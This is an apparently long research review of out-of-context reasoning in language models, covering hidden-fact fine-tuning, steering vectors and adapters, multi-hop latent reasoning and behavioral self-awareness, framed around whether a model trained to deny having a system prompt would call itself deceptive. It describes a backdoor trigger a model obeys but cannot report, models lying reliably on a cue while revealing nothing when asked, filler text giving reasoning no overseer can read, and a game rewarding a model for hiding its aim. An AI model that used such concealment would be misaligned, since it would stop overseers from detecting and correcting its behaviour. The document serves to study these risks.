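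The comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning is generally better. The fine-tuned models had far more data, up to 32,000 relevant examples, and the researchers chose the tasks to demonstrate out-of-context reasoning. Newer models also did better with the documents in the prompt, although GPT-4o still fell short of the fine-tuned models on the distance task and on free-form questions about the hidden cities.

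Language models still have some difficulty learning structure from a prompt. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) gave frontier reasoning models long random walks through an arrangement of states, then a task that depended on the arrangement. Many of these models, which could write out their reasoning, did markedly better than open-weight models, but none solved the task completely.

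Showing a model a set of transcripts and asking what they have in common may be a poor test of what it would learn from training on them. GPT-3.5 failed this kind of test on three tasks where it learned the hidden fact through fine-tuning.

### GPT-4, Llama 3 and a replication

Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on the same data for four of the five tasks, leaving out functions because of the cost. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four, averaged over each task's test questions. On locations, it was also better at the training task itself, with an error of about 180 km compared with 280 km for GPT-3.5. On the other three tasks, the two models had learned the training data equally well, so GPT-4's advantage there came from making better use of what it had learned.

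Some of that advantage may come from general ability. The researchers think GPT-4's better reasoning probably explains part of its lead on the coins task, and GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 when asked directly for a coin's exact bias. The two models may also differ in architecture and in how OpenAI fine-tunes them, neither of which is public. However, the researchers chose the training settings for GPT-3.5 and reused them for GPT-4, so Evans thinks the comparison probably understates the difference. He also said that two models are too few to extrapolate from.

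In the only comparison within a model family, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on the parity task. The larger model was better at using a hidden value inside a short program, but the smaller one was better at stating the value when asked, which is closer to what self-attribution requires.

All of these models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the locations and functions tasks with Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, and partly replicated the results. When they added LoRA adapters to all of the model's layers, it showed almost no out-of-context reasoning on either task. With an adapter on just one layer, it did well on the function 3x + 2 and had some success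 with locations. They suggest that the smaller adapter is less likely to overfit the training set, and found that it works much like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's activations.

Whether the same model showed the ability thus depended on how the researchers fine-tuned it. A failure with one training method is therefore only weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. Comparisons of model sizes can also mislead, because a method that works well for one size may not work well for another.

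### A hidden fact without a name

In four of the five tasks, the latent has a name, such as "City 50337" or "KLS". The name signals that there is something to infer, and the model can store the answer in its representation of the name. Such representations can hold a good deal of information. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* obtained above-chance scores on relations such as *a* < *b* by training only the representations of the new symbols.

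Training a model to deny having a system prompt provides no such name, because the examples contain only questions and denials, with nothing to indicate that a disposition lies behind them. The mixture task comes closest to this situation. For each model, the researchers chose two of five functions: x + 5, x − 1, 3x, x modulo 2, and x/2 rounded down. Each training document contained a general instruction, such as to map the input to the output, followed by three input-output pairs, all from one of the two functions. The documents never named a function or mentioned that there were two.

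After 6,000 documents, GPT-3.5 had learned the training task almost perfectly. A model can't know which function applies to the first input in a document, so its best strategy is to divide its probability equally between the two possible outputs, and the models came close to doing this. The researchers then listed all five functions and asked the models which ones a document could use. An answer counted as correct only if it named exactly the two right functions. A model that picked two functions at random would be right one time in ten.

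GPT-3.5 beat the baseline, but its scores were poor. It also beat the baseline when asked how many functions there were and what the largest or smallest possible output was for a given input. So a model can learn and report some facts about an unnamed latent. But GPT-3.5 was much better at producing the right outputs than at saying what produced them. If the trained lie works the same way, a model could deny having a system prompt almost every time and still be poor at describing what it does.

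Even this task was easier than the case of the trained lie in some respects. A single document is enough to identify one of the two functions, since turning −1 into −2 and −59 into −60 means subtracting 1. The model needs to combine documents only to learn that there are two functions and which two they are. The test questions also began with a prompt in the training format, with the outputs blanked out, because this improved the scores. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have tied what it learned to that format. In the interview, Evans said that the task was meant to rule out the theory that a latent needs a name, and was "not intended to be scary or impressive".

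### When the hidden fact is about the model

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classifies both inferring a hidden variable and inferring one's own trained behavior as inductive out-of-context reasoning. Both involve a pattern spread over many examples. But "City 50337" appears in both the training documents and the question, which links the question to what the model learned. The question "Are you honest?" shares no words with a denial about a system prompt. To answer it from what it learned in training, the model would have to connect "you" with whatever produced the denials, and none of the five tasks requires such a connection.

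Before fine-tuning, the model has also learned nothing about City 50337, but it has been trained on a great deal of text about AI assistants, and developers usually train it to describe itself as helpful and honest. The Ankara example suggests that a strong expectation can outweigh good evidence. Experiments about the model itself are also harder to design. Researchers can swap the names of 19 functions to get a baseline, but there is only one "you", so they have to compare models that had different training, as they did with the 0.7 and 0.8 coins.

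A description of a model's behavior is correct only if it matches what the model actually does, which can differ from its training data, whereas City 50337 is Paris whatever the model learns. In the coins task, for example, models trained on a coin that landed heads 80% of the time predicted heads about 97% of the time, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine. The correct answer would be 0.8 for the coin but 0.97 for the model's own predictions. When Treutlein and colleagues rescored the models' free-form answers against those predictions, GPT-4's score rose and GPT-3.5's fell, a result the researchers judged inconclusive.

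## What fine-tuning changes inside the model

After fine-tuning on distances to City 50337, GPT-3.5 could name the local food, so the training must have changed more than its distance predictions. Behavioral tests can't show what that change was, but with an open-weight model, researchers can compare the network's internal numbers before and after fine-tuning. In several cases, they have found a surprisingly simple difference.

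### Activations, steering vectors and adapters

A language model turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The model predicts the next token from the final vector. These vectors are called activations, and in GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, each contains 1,600 numbers. Many researchers work on the assumption that abstract concepts correspond roughly to directions in the space of these vectors, which *Why Steering Works* (2026) calls the linear representation hypothesis.

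If that is right, moving an activation along a direction should change how strongly the model expresses a concept. A steering vector *v* does this by addition:

*h*′ = *h* + *v*

Here *h* is the activation the model would have had and *h*′ is the one that later layers receive. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made such vectors by subtracting a model's activations on one prompt from its activations on another. A model given the words "I hate you because" continued with an insult, but it continued with a declaration of love when they added the difference between "Love" and "Hate" to its activations. A vector for weddings made GPT-2-XL mention them in more than 90% of its continuations, compared with about 2% normally.

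A LoRA adapter changes the weights instead. Part of each layer multiplies an incoming vector *x* by a matrix of weights *W*. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing *W* and training two much smaller matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product is added to it:

*h* = (*W* + (α/*r*)*BA*)*x*

The rank *r* is the number of rows in *A* and of columns in *B*, and α is a constant that scales the change. *B* starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, full fine-tuning trains *dk* numbers and the adapter trains *r*(*d* + *k*). For a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix, as in the largest GPT-3 model, full fine-tuning trains 151 million numbers and a rank-1 adapter trains about 25,000.

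The rank-1 case also shows how an adapter resembles a steering vector. *A* is then a single row *a*, *B* is a single column *b*, and the formula becomes

*h* = *Wx* + α(*a*·*x*)*b*

The adapter always adds a multiple of the same vector *b*, and the input affects only the multiple, *a*·*x*. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly describes higher-rank adapters as sums of steering directions whose strengths depend on the input.

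An adapter could therefore learn to change the model's activations only for certain inputs. If *a*·*x* were large when a user asks about the system prompt and close to zero otherwise, the adapter would change the activations only in those conversations. If *a*·*x* were about the same for every input, the adapter would add nearly the same vector each time, including for questions about refunds and safety tests.

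### An adapter that acts like one vector

Wang and colleagues looked at which of these happens in Gemma 3 12B. Besides the hidden cities and functions, they used a task in which the model learns to always choose the risky option, or always the safe one, in scenarios that don't label the options. They then tested whether the model describes itself as risky or safe. They trained rank-64 adapters, which can add many combinations of 64 directions.

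For each task, the researchers took the best single-layer adapter and recorded the vector it added at each of 20 tokens from a training example and 20 tokens from an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson's 1805 pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet. They compared these 40 vectors in pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Almost all the similarities had an absolute value close to 1, so an adapter trained on distances to a hidden city added vectors along nearly the same line in activation space even when the model read about Nelson.

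This result alone doesn't show that the adapter adds a constant, because the measure ignores length and the absolute value ignores sign. The adapter could still add much more on some inputs than on others. So Wang and colleagues also replaced the adapter with fixed vectors, computed from the average direction and size of its additions. For the function 3*x* + 2, these vectors also produced out-of-context reasoning when added at early layers, though less reliably than the adapter. Most of the effect seems to come from the constant part, and some from the part that varies with the input.

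They then trained steering vectors from scratch, without an adapter, and these did as well as the adapters or better on the risk, function and location tasks. But for functions and locations, the researchers added the vector only at the tokens of the code name, so they themselves supplied the condition for when it applied. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) later found that single vectors also reproduce self-reports about other trained behaviors, with a different vector for each kind of behavior.

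Wang and colleagues propose a "fuzzy hypothesis" to explain this. They suggest that the model already has a representation of the concept from pretraining, which many of its circuits (the parts of the network that carry out particular tasks) use. Fine-tuning then finds a vector that moves the activations toward the concept. If a code name stands for Tokyo, for example, the circuits that produce countries, languages and dishes would already take "Tokyo" as an input. Once training on distances had moved the code name's activations toward Tokyo, those circuits would produce the right dish without further training.

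Some of the vectors support this directly. The researchers compared the vector from a model trained to choose safely with the directions that represent output words. The ten closest included "cautious", "lowering", and words for reduction in Chinese and Russian, but also "clarinet". The vector for Tokyo gave only meaningless fragments.

### Results that limit this account

The adapters that behaved like one vector were confined to a single layer. Adapters on every layer almost entirely failed on functions and locations, but they did let the model describe itself as risky or safe. Fine-tuning usually changes many layers, so the clearest evidence for the hypothesis comes from a restricted kind of training. The failure on functions and locations also means that a model can fit the training data without moving toward the general concept.

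Training runs on the same function with different random seeds also produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another. If the model had a single direction for "divide by four", one would expect each run to find it. The learned vectors were also unlike the obvious candidate, the activations for the real concept minus those for the code name, although that candidate worked well too at early layers. Perhaps many vectors can trigger the same circuits. The hypothesis could then still hold, but an auditor couldn't look for a disposition by checking one known direction.

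Unusually uniform training data may also produce a constant shift. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers measured how fine-tuning had changed each model's activations on the first five tokens of random web pages. Adding this average change back at greater strength made a model produce text resembling its training data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking produced recipes. An AI agent that could see these results and ask the model five questions identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no access to the activations did so for 39%.

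Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes these traces. When every training example shares a theme, a model can reduce its errors by representing that theme all the time. After they removed this constant shift from three small models, all three got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. Adding one ordinary document for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably, but sometimes the model also learned the intended facts less well. Broad training of the kind that produces a chat model left few or no traces.

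A dataset of only denials would be about as uniform as these datasets. If a developer mixed the denials into ordinary post-training data, the change inside the model might be much less constant across inputs. Experiments that train a model on only one behavior may therefore overstate how much training it to lie changes the model as a whole.

### A trigger the model did not report

Even a constant steering vector can produce behavior that depends on a condition. Wang and colleagues tested this with a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. They trained Gemma to choose the risky option when the trigger was present and the safe one otherwise. Although they always added the same vector at the last token before the answer, the model chose correctly almost every time on new scenarios.

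The researchers' tentative explanation involves attention, the mechanism through which a token's vector takes in information from earlier tokens. An attention layer computes a "query" from the current token and a "key" from each earlier one, and copies information from wherever the two match. The steering vector may change the last token's query so that it matches the trigger's key. The layer would then copy over something that favors risk only if the trigger is present. When the researchers restored the original queries in all the later layers, the trigger stopped working. The evidence is preliminary, but it does show that the same change inside a model can produce different behavior on different inputs.

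The model then failed to report that it had a backdoor, and it did worse on these questions than the original model. An adapter also did poorly, so the failure wasn't specific to steering vectors. Wang and colleagues note that the first study to use this task got better results.

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found a similar failure in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, even though the models could reason in writing before guessing the trigger. The researchers attribute this to the reversal curse, since the models were trained to produce the behavior from the trigger but had to infer the trigger from the behavior. Training on reversed examples barely helped, although they cite earlier work where it helped larger models.

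This matters for deception because a developer can test a model or ask it whether it misleads people. Asking would be most useful when the model lies only in response to a cue that the tests leave out, since a model that could name the cue would tell the developer what to test. Gemma's weights contained enough information for it to respond to the trigger almost perfectly, but it couldn't use that information to describe itself. So a model could lie very reliably when a cue appears and reveal nothing about this when asked, at least after ordinary fine-tuning.

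### Facts that merely occur together

Wang and colleagues describe what changes in the network, but not why training favors a change that generalizes. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) offer a mathematical explanation for a very simple network and report experiments on five open-weight models.

The experiments used 100 invented people in five groups of 20. Everyone in a group shared a fact, such as living in Paris, and an implication, such as speaking French. The training data gave the fact for all 20 but the implication for only four. The researchers then tested the models on the other 16. In one version, the implication matched the real world. In the others it was arbitrary, because each city was paired with the wrong language or people who played a certain sport all listened to the same kind of music.

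The table gives the average rank of the answer that fits the pattern, among ten candidates. Zero means the model always ranked it first. Random ordering would give 4.5, and a model that had learned only the type of answer, such as a kind of music, would get 2.

| Model | City and its real language | City and a wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and disliked color | Sport and music |
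|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

All five models learned the realistic link almost perfectly. They also learned most of the arbitrary links to some degree, with 17 of the 20 scores below 2, though several only slightly. For each model and link, the researchers chose the learning rate that scored best on the test people, which makes the results look better. They got broadly similar results when they used real people's names and randomly paired birthplaces with sports.

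Huang and colleagues call the arbitrary conclusions hallucinations. The term seems a little harsh, because the pattern held for every person whose implication was given in the training data. But four people are weak evidence that basketball players listen to jazz, and the models often acted as if four were enough.

The mathematical account concerns a network with one attention layer, which multiplies an output matrix by a value matrix. Theorists often merge the two into one matrix because it can represent the same functions. Huang and colleagues trained both versions of the network on 20 groups of four subjects, giving the implication for only one subject per group. Both learned the training data perfectly, but only the version with separate matrices inferred the missing implications.

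A small example shows why. Suppose Alice and Raul both live in Paris, and the training data also states that Alice speaks French. The network has to store a 1 for each stated fact, and the entry for Raul's French, *x*, is free:

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Paris | 1 | 1 |
| Speaks French | 1 | *x* |

Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, tends toward a small solution among those that fit the data. For the merged matrix, size means the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Here that is √(3 + *x*²), which is smallest at *x* = 0, so the network learns nothing about Raul's French.

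For separate matrices, the measure is the nuclear norm, which is low when a few repeated patterns can make up the table. For *x* between 0 and 1, it equals √(*x*² − 2*x* + 5), which falls from about 2.24 at *x* = 0 to its minimum of 2 at *x* = 1. Giving Raul the same column as Alice produces a lower norm than giving him a different one, so the network predicts that he speaks French.

In the general result, the network prefers the inferred answer to any wrong one by a margin of at least

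min(√(*m*_train / *m*_test), 1)

where *m*_train and *m*_test are the numbers of people in each group with and without a stated implication, and the margin for trained answers is at least 1. With 4 and 16 people, as in the experiments on language models, the bound is one half. It stays above zero as long as the data gives the implication for even one person. Nothing in the formula depends on whether living in Paris causes people to speak French. The network would infer that Raul codes in Java just as readily if Alice did.

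The proof covers one simplified layer with a fixed attention pattern, so it offers only a possible explanation for why large models behave similarly. The theorem doesn't cover LoRA updates, although a LoRA update is also a product of two matrices and its rank limits how many separate patterns it can contain.

A model could reach a false conclusion about itself in the same way. Suppose that in its pretraining text, characters who deny having secret instructions usually deceive people about other things too. If the model is then trained to make that denial as the Assistant, it may infer that the Assistant also deceives people about other things. It might say "I mislead people" while being truthful about everything except its system prompt. Huang and colleagues tested only statements about other people, and their data contained no exceptions, such as a Parisian who speaks no French. It is therefore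 unknown how many honest dialogues it would take to break such a link.

### Reasoning about training, or moving a concept

The results so far on out-of-context reasoning have two possible explanations. The model may reason about its training, working out what would explain the examples. Or training may move the model toward one general concept, and the conclusions follow because the rest of the network already uses that concept.

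The two readings predict different mistakes. A model that reasoned about its training should be able to report a trigger it reliably responds to, and should be cautious about a link between sport and music that is based on four people. A model that training had moved toward a concept would acquire whatever the network associates with that concept, whether or not the examples supported it. The results on Gemma and on arbitrary links fit the second reading better. The five models learned the realistic link more easily, but this doesn't favor either reading, since knowledge from pretraining would help in both cases.

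The second reading still involves inference, but it happens in the training procedure. Gradient descent picks out Tokyo from all the world's cities by reducing the errors in predicted distances, and the model itself need never go through the steps of an argument. Both readings may be true, but of different tasks or models. Wang and colleagues studied one model of moderate size, and a more capable one might combine facts in ways that no single vector can reproduce.

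On the first reading, whether a model trained to lie calls itself a liar depends on how well it can reason without writing out the steps. On the second, it depends more on which concepts the model learned in pretraining and which of those fine-tuning can most easily draw on, so the model could call itself a liar without ever having reasoned about its past behavior.

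## Whether larger models reason better without help in the prompt

The inference step combines the claim that models draw general facts from scattered training data with the claim that larger models do it better. Experiments with hidden cities and coins support the first claim. The second is harder to assess, partly because "larger" can refer to several things that usually change together.

The cleanest comparison is between models of one family that differ only in their number of parameters. The GPT-3 models in the chatbot experiments come close to this, and their average score rose with size. Training compute, the total amount of arithmetic in training, grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text, so a developer can increase it without making the model bigger. A comparison between a new commercial model and its predecessor, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, mixes the effects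 of size and compute with those of changes in data, post-training and perhaps architecture. It can support a forecast that the next models will be better, which may be what matters most for safety, but it can't show that size caused the improvement or that a small model trained with newer methods would lack the ability.

### Three abilities behind one score

The chatbot scores combined three abilities: recalling a fact, doing the task when the fact is in the prompt (execution), and linking the two when the prompt doesn't mention the fact. If each rate counts only the cases in which the model has the abilities before it, the rates multiply:

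score = recall × execution × linking

Suppose a small model recalls 60% of the facts, can carry out 50% of the tasks, and makes the link 30% of the time. It scores 9%. A large model that recalls 95% of the facts and can carry out 90% of the tasks, but still makes the link 30% of the time, scores about 26%. The score nearly triples without any improvement in linking, the ability that step 1 is about.

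Questions that combine two facts make it easier to separate these abilities. Researchers can test recall by asking for each fact on its own, and execution by letting the model write down the intermediate step. If a model passes both tests but fails when it has to answer immediately, it probably has trouble with linking.

Success is harder to interpret, because the model may have answered without linking the facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could correctly answer "the United States" because her name and that country often appear together, or because the United States is a common answer. They therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together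 in training. A larger model can memorize more of these associations, so it can do better on unfiltered questions without being better at linking facts.

### How training documents affect larger models

Grosse and colleagues' influence estimates offer some evidence of linking that doesn't depend on a test score. Besides the shutdown example, they studied a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to accept a little harm in exchange for more helpfulness and warns of "a race to the bottom". The passage they show as influential for the model with 810 million parameters contained that phrase but was about parody and misinformation. The passage for the model with 52 billion parameters was about designing an AI agent's objectives so that the agent doesn't damage its surroundings.

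The two models differed much less on simple factual questions, such as how economists measure inflation. For models of every size, the 100 most influential passages often contained the information needed to answer. The main difference therefore seems to be that the larger model draws more on material related only by theme.

The method estimates influence without retraining the model:

*I*(*z*) = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

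θ stands for the model's weights, *L*(*z*, θ) is the model's error on a passage *z*, and *f* is the log-probability of the reply. The term −*H*⁻¹∇*L* estimates how the weights would shift if the passage counted for more in training, where *H* accounts for the curvature of the total error. Multiplying by ∇*f* converts that shift into a change in the reply's log-probability. The passage about parody scored 0.68 in the small model, so one more copy of it would roughly double the probability of the reply. The passage about AI agents scored 0.13 in the large model, so one more copy would raise the probability by about 13%.

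The formula assumes that the weights change only slightly from their final values. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss larger changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits, and linking may depend on such changes. They also analyzed only part of each layer's weights. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested such estimates on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. One reason they give is that a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behavior. The trend toward more abstract influences is suggestive, but it is weak evidence by itself.

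### Combining two facts without writing anything down

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided memorized answers by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" (a fictional city). For 450 pairs, the models also practiced combining the facts, because the training data included the combined question (in which city was Russ's spouse born?) and its answer, sometimes with the steps spelled out. For the other 243 pairs, the models saw only the separate facts in training and were then tested on the combined question.

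All four models recalled the separate facts, and they did well on the combined questions when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, none did better than chance. The researchers could also measure the probabilities Llama and Qwen gave to answers, and both models gave the correct answer about the same probability as a random answer from the test set. GPT-4o is presumably much larger than GPT-4o-mini, but it did no better without written steps and did worse with them. The researchers think the worse result may reflect how OpenAI's fine-tuning service works.

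One possible explanation is that the model stores the facts in the wrong order across its layers. It has to find Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than the one that stores Hay's birthplace, because the computation can't return to an earlier layer. If training had placed the facts in layers at random, about half of the pairs would be in a usable order, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the correct order by training the early layers of Llama 3 on the marriages and later ones on the birthplaces. Performance stayed close to chance. Training the model to represent the missing spouse in its activations didn't help either.

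However, the same study found that models could link two facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They also succeeded when one fact was invented but the other came from pretraining. For example, after learning that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favorite programming language. So the failure with two invented facts doesn't show a general inability to link facts.

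Balesni and colleagues found that frontier models answered questions about real people and places better with written steps than without, though the gap may shrink as models get larger. They caution that memorized answers could explain this and conclude that it remains unclear how the ability scales with model size.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, varied size within one family. They trained three GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. One group of people appeared in training text only through single facts. The models then had to answer questions about this group, such as when someone's friend was born:

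| Parameters | Single facts | Two facts combined |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 93% | 1% |
| 354 million | 94% | 1% |
| 774 million | 94% | 1% |

The models did much better on people who had also appeared in text combining two facts. With the best mixture of such text, GPT-2 answered 76% of the two-fact questions correctly for people in this group who did not appear in fine-tuning. The ability never transferred to people who had appeared only in single facts. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable method for combining facts.

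They argue that no number of parameters can make up for a missing training signal. That is a strong conclusion to draw from very small models whose sizes vary only sixfold, although they also cite earlier work that found a similar gap in models with up to 175 billion parameters. They leave open whether ordinary pretraining text, in which related facts often appear close together, might supply the signal.

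### Longer training and more layers

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, studied when the ability to link facts appears during training. They trained a GPT-2-style model with eight layers from scratch on facts about invented symbols. Every fact appeared on its own, and some also appeared as part of two-fact training questions. The model was then tested on new combinations, with results that depended on which facts had been part of such questions:

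| First fact had appeared in two-fact questions | Second fact had appeared in two-fact questions | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Learned after the model had memorized its training data |
| No | Yes | Learned later still |
| Yes | No | Not learned |
| No | No | Not learned |

The model stayed the same size throughout. It first memorized the training data, including the two-fact questions, and began to answer new ones only after much more training. More training compute can therefore enable a model to link facts without adding parameters. The mix of data also mattered. The model learned to answer two-fact questions whose first fact had appeared in training only on its own when 80% of the facts were available for two-fact questions, but not when 50% or 30% were.

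The second fact caused the difficulty. When the researchers removed a fact from the second position in all the training questions, the model couldn't use it there in the test, even if training had included the same fact in the first position. This may also explain why models could name the creator of Kevin's favorite language. Pretraining text probably mentions Python's creator in many ways, including some that never name the language.

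Ye and colleagues also trained larger models, which soon formed a consistent internal representation of the intermediate entity, the equivalent of Russ's spouse. But the models' answers to new combinations improved only gradually. The researchers infer that a model has to learn separately how to use that representation. They describe their findings as preliminary guidance for real language models, which have much richer knowledge.

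*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in an eight-layer model and traced it to how the layers divide the work. In the Russ and Hay example, a model that learns where Hay was born can look up the city in its lower layers, and its upper layers only have to turn that result into an output word. When the question is about the birthplace of Russ's spouse, the lower layers have to find Hay first, so the upper layers would have to look up the city, which training on single facts has not taught them to do.

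The researchers then made the model run the same four layers twice instead of running eight different ones. The second pass could use whatever the layers had learned about looking up facts in the first, and the model learned to answer all four types of question. It got better at linking facts even though it had fewer separate parameters.

Size could still help by adding layers. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style models on questions that combined two, three or four facts. The number of layers required grew linearly with the number of facts, and the training data required grew exponentially. Starting with easier questions reduced the data requirement but didn't remove it. *Opening the Black Box*, a 2026 survey of research on multi-step reasoning, calls layer depth the primary bottleneck for reasoning without written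 steps. Models would fail at questions of a given length until they had enough layers, and could then succeed if their training data were suitable. Performance on those questions would jump at some size and improve little beyond it.

### Newer commercial models

Small models trained on invented symbols may be a poor guide to current systems. In his 2026 primer, Evans recommends starting with three 2025 posts by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which he calls "a notable update on past work". One is titled *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* ("no-CoT" means without a written chain of thought). Another reports that recent models can reason better internally when the prompt contains filler text or repeats the problem. The extra text gives the network more positions to compute at, but it contains no reasoning for an overseer to read.

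These results suggest that the failures of GPT-3 and GPT-4o aren't lasting limits, but they don't isolate the effect of size. Greenblatt's third post measures how well models do mathematics without written steps. Memorized facts are less of a problem there because the numbers can vary, but *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) warns that models may still get the right answer through shallow rules of thumb.

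### Facts learned in only one direction

The reversal curse can occur even when a question requires only one fact. Suppose a model is trained on many documents stating that Mira Tolland is the director of the Halden Observatory, always with her name first. It may answer correctly when asked what Mira Tolland does but fail when asked who directs the observatory, even though a person who had read the same statement could answer both questions.

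Not every reversed sentence is a fair test. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the task through a relation and its valid inverse, such as "directs" and "has as its director". "Mira Tolland is an astronomer" doesn't imply that any given astronomer is Mira Tolland, so a model that doesn't reverse it hasn't failed.

Grosse and colleagues found a matching limit in their influence estimates. A passage had a significant influence only when the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the reply. When the order was reversed, the influence fell almost to zero, even in their larger models, where influences were otherwise abstract.

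Changes to training can reduce the problem. One approach hides words throughout a text and trains the model to fill them in, so it sometimes has to predict "Mira Tolland" from the rest of the sentence. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared methods of this kind on four sets of reversal questions. The methods worked only if training made the model predict the entity that the reversed question asks for. Even then, the models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. Correct answers in both directions are therefore not good evidence that a model has inferred one from the other.

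It is still unclear how much the reversal curse affects current frontier models. Evans's primer describes it as a fundamental limitation of models that predict text one token at a time, but that description refers to a 2023 paper. A good test would need facts that appear in only one direction in the model's training data, which rules out most famous facts.

### What the trend covers

Some out-of-context conclusions don't require the model to combine facts when it answers. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested relations such as *a* < *b* and found that the trained representations of the new symbols had an orderly structure, which suggested that most of the reasoning had happened during training. For example, if training places *a*, *b* and *c* in order along a line, a model can compare *a* with *c* without going through *b*.

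A shortage of layers would affect conclusions of this kind less. The hidden cities are probably another example, since a model that has learned to treat City 50337 as Paris doesn't need to work out the city's location again for each question. A model would presumably learn "I mislead people" from thousands of denials the same way. The failures with Russ and Hay are therefore weak evidence against the inference that the four-step argument depends on.

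But most of the evidence about size comes from other tasks. For inferring one hidden fact from many examples, the main evidence is that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, along with a mixed result from two Llama 3 models. For acting on descriptions, larger GPT-3 models scored higher, but there was little clear improvement with size after correcting for how well the models did when given the information in the prompt. For combining two separately learned facts, size made no difference in controlled comparisons, but the training data and the arrangement of layers did.

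It is reasonable to expect newer and larger models to draw more conclusions from their training data, if only because they recall more and can do more with what they recall. There is much less evidence that the ability to link facts itself improves steadily with the number of parameters. A forecast for a particular model would have to consider both its size and what its training data gave it practice combining.

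## Models that describe the behavior they were trained into

When researchers fine-tune a model on thousands of decisions that all favor a gamble, the model learns to favor gambles, though the examples never state that rule. Behavioral self-awareness is a model's ability to correctly describe such a rule in its own behavior, with no examples of the behavior in the prompt and no training in self-description. Self-attribution, the second step of the argument, depends on this ability.

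In the notation used for the hidden cities, the latent *z* is now a policy π, which gives the probability of each reply to each prompt. The training examples pair prompts *x*ᵢ with replies drawn from the policy, and the test question *Q* is about the policy itself:

*y*ᵢ ~ π(· | *x*ᵢ)  and  *Q* ~ φ_E(π)

Fine-tuning rewards the model for imitating π, never for describing it, and a single example reveals very little. Suppose one example shows a model choosing a 50% chance of $300 over a certain $100. The gamble is worth $150 on average, so someone with no taste for risk might choose it too. A single choice of a gamble worth less than the certain amount could be a mistake, but hundreds of such choices indicate a preference for risk. A model that answers "risk" when asked what it prefers has to infer this from the examples as a group, so researchers classify the ability as inductive out-of-context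 reasoning.

Betley and colleagues reported the first cases in January 2025. According to later papers, they found that models fine-tuned on a behavior could sometimes describe it, even though none of the training examples named it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on insecure code that states "The code I write is insecure". In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues add that the ability is unreliable unless researchers train it.

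### Risky bets, insecure code and a word game

Bozoukov and colleagues took three tasks from that first study and looked for the smallest change to a model that would produce a self-description. They trained one model to take risky bets, another to write code with security flaws, and a third to play a game called Make Me Say. In this game, the model tries to get the user to say a secret word, either "ring" or "spring", without using the word itself or revealing that there is a game. The model wins only if the user says the word and can't work out afterwards what it was. This task is the closest of the three to deception because the model has to hide its aim to win.

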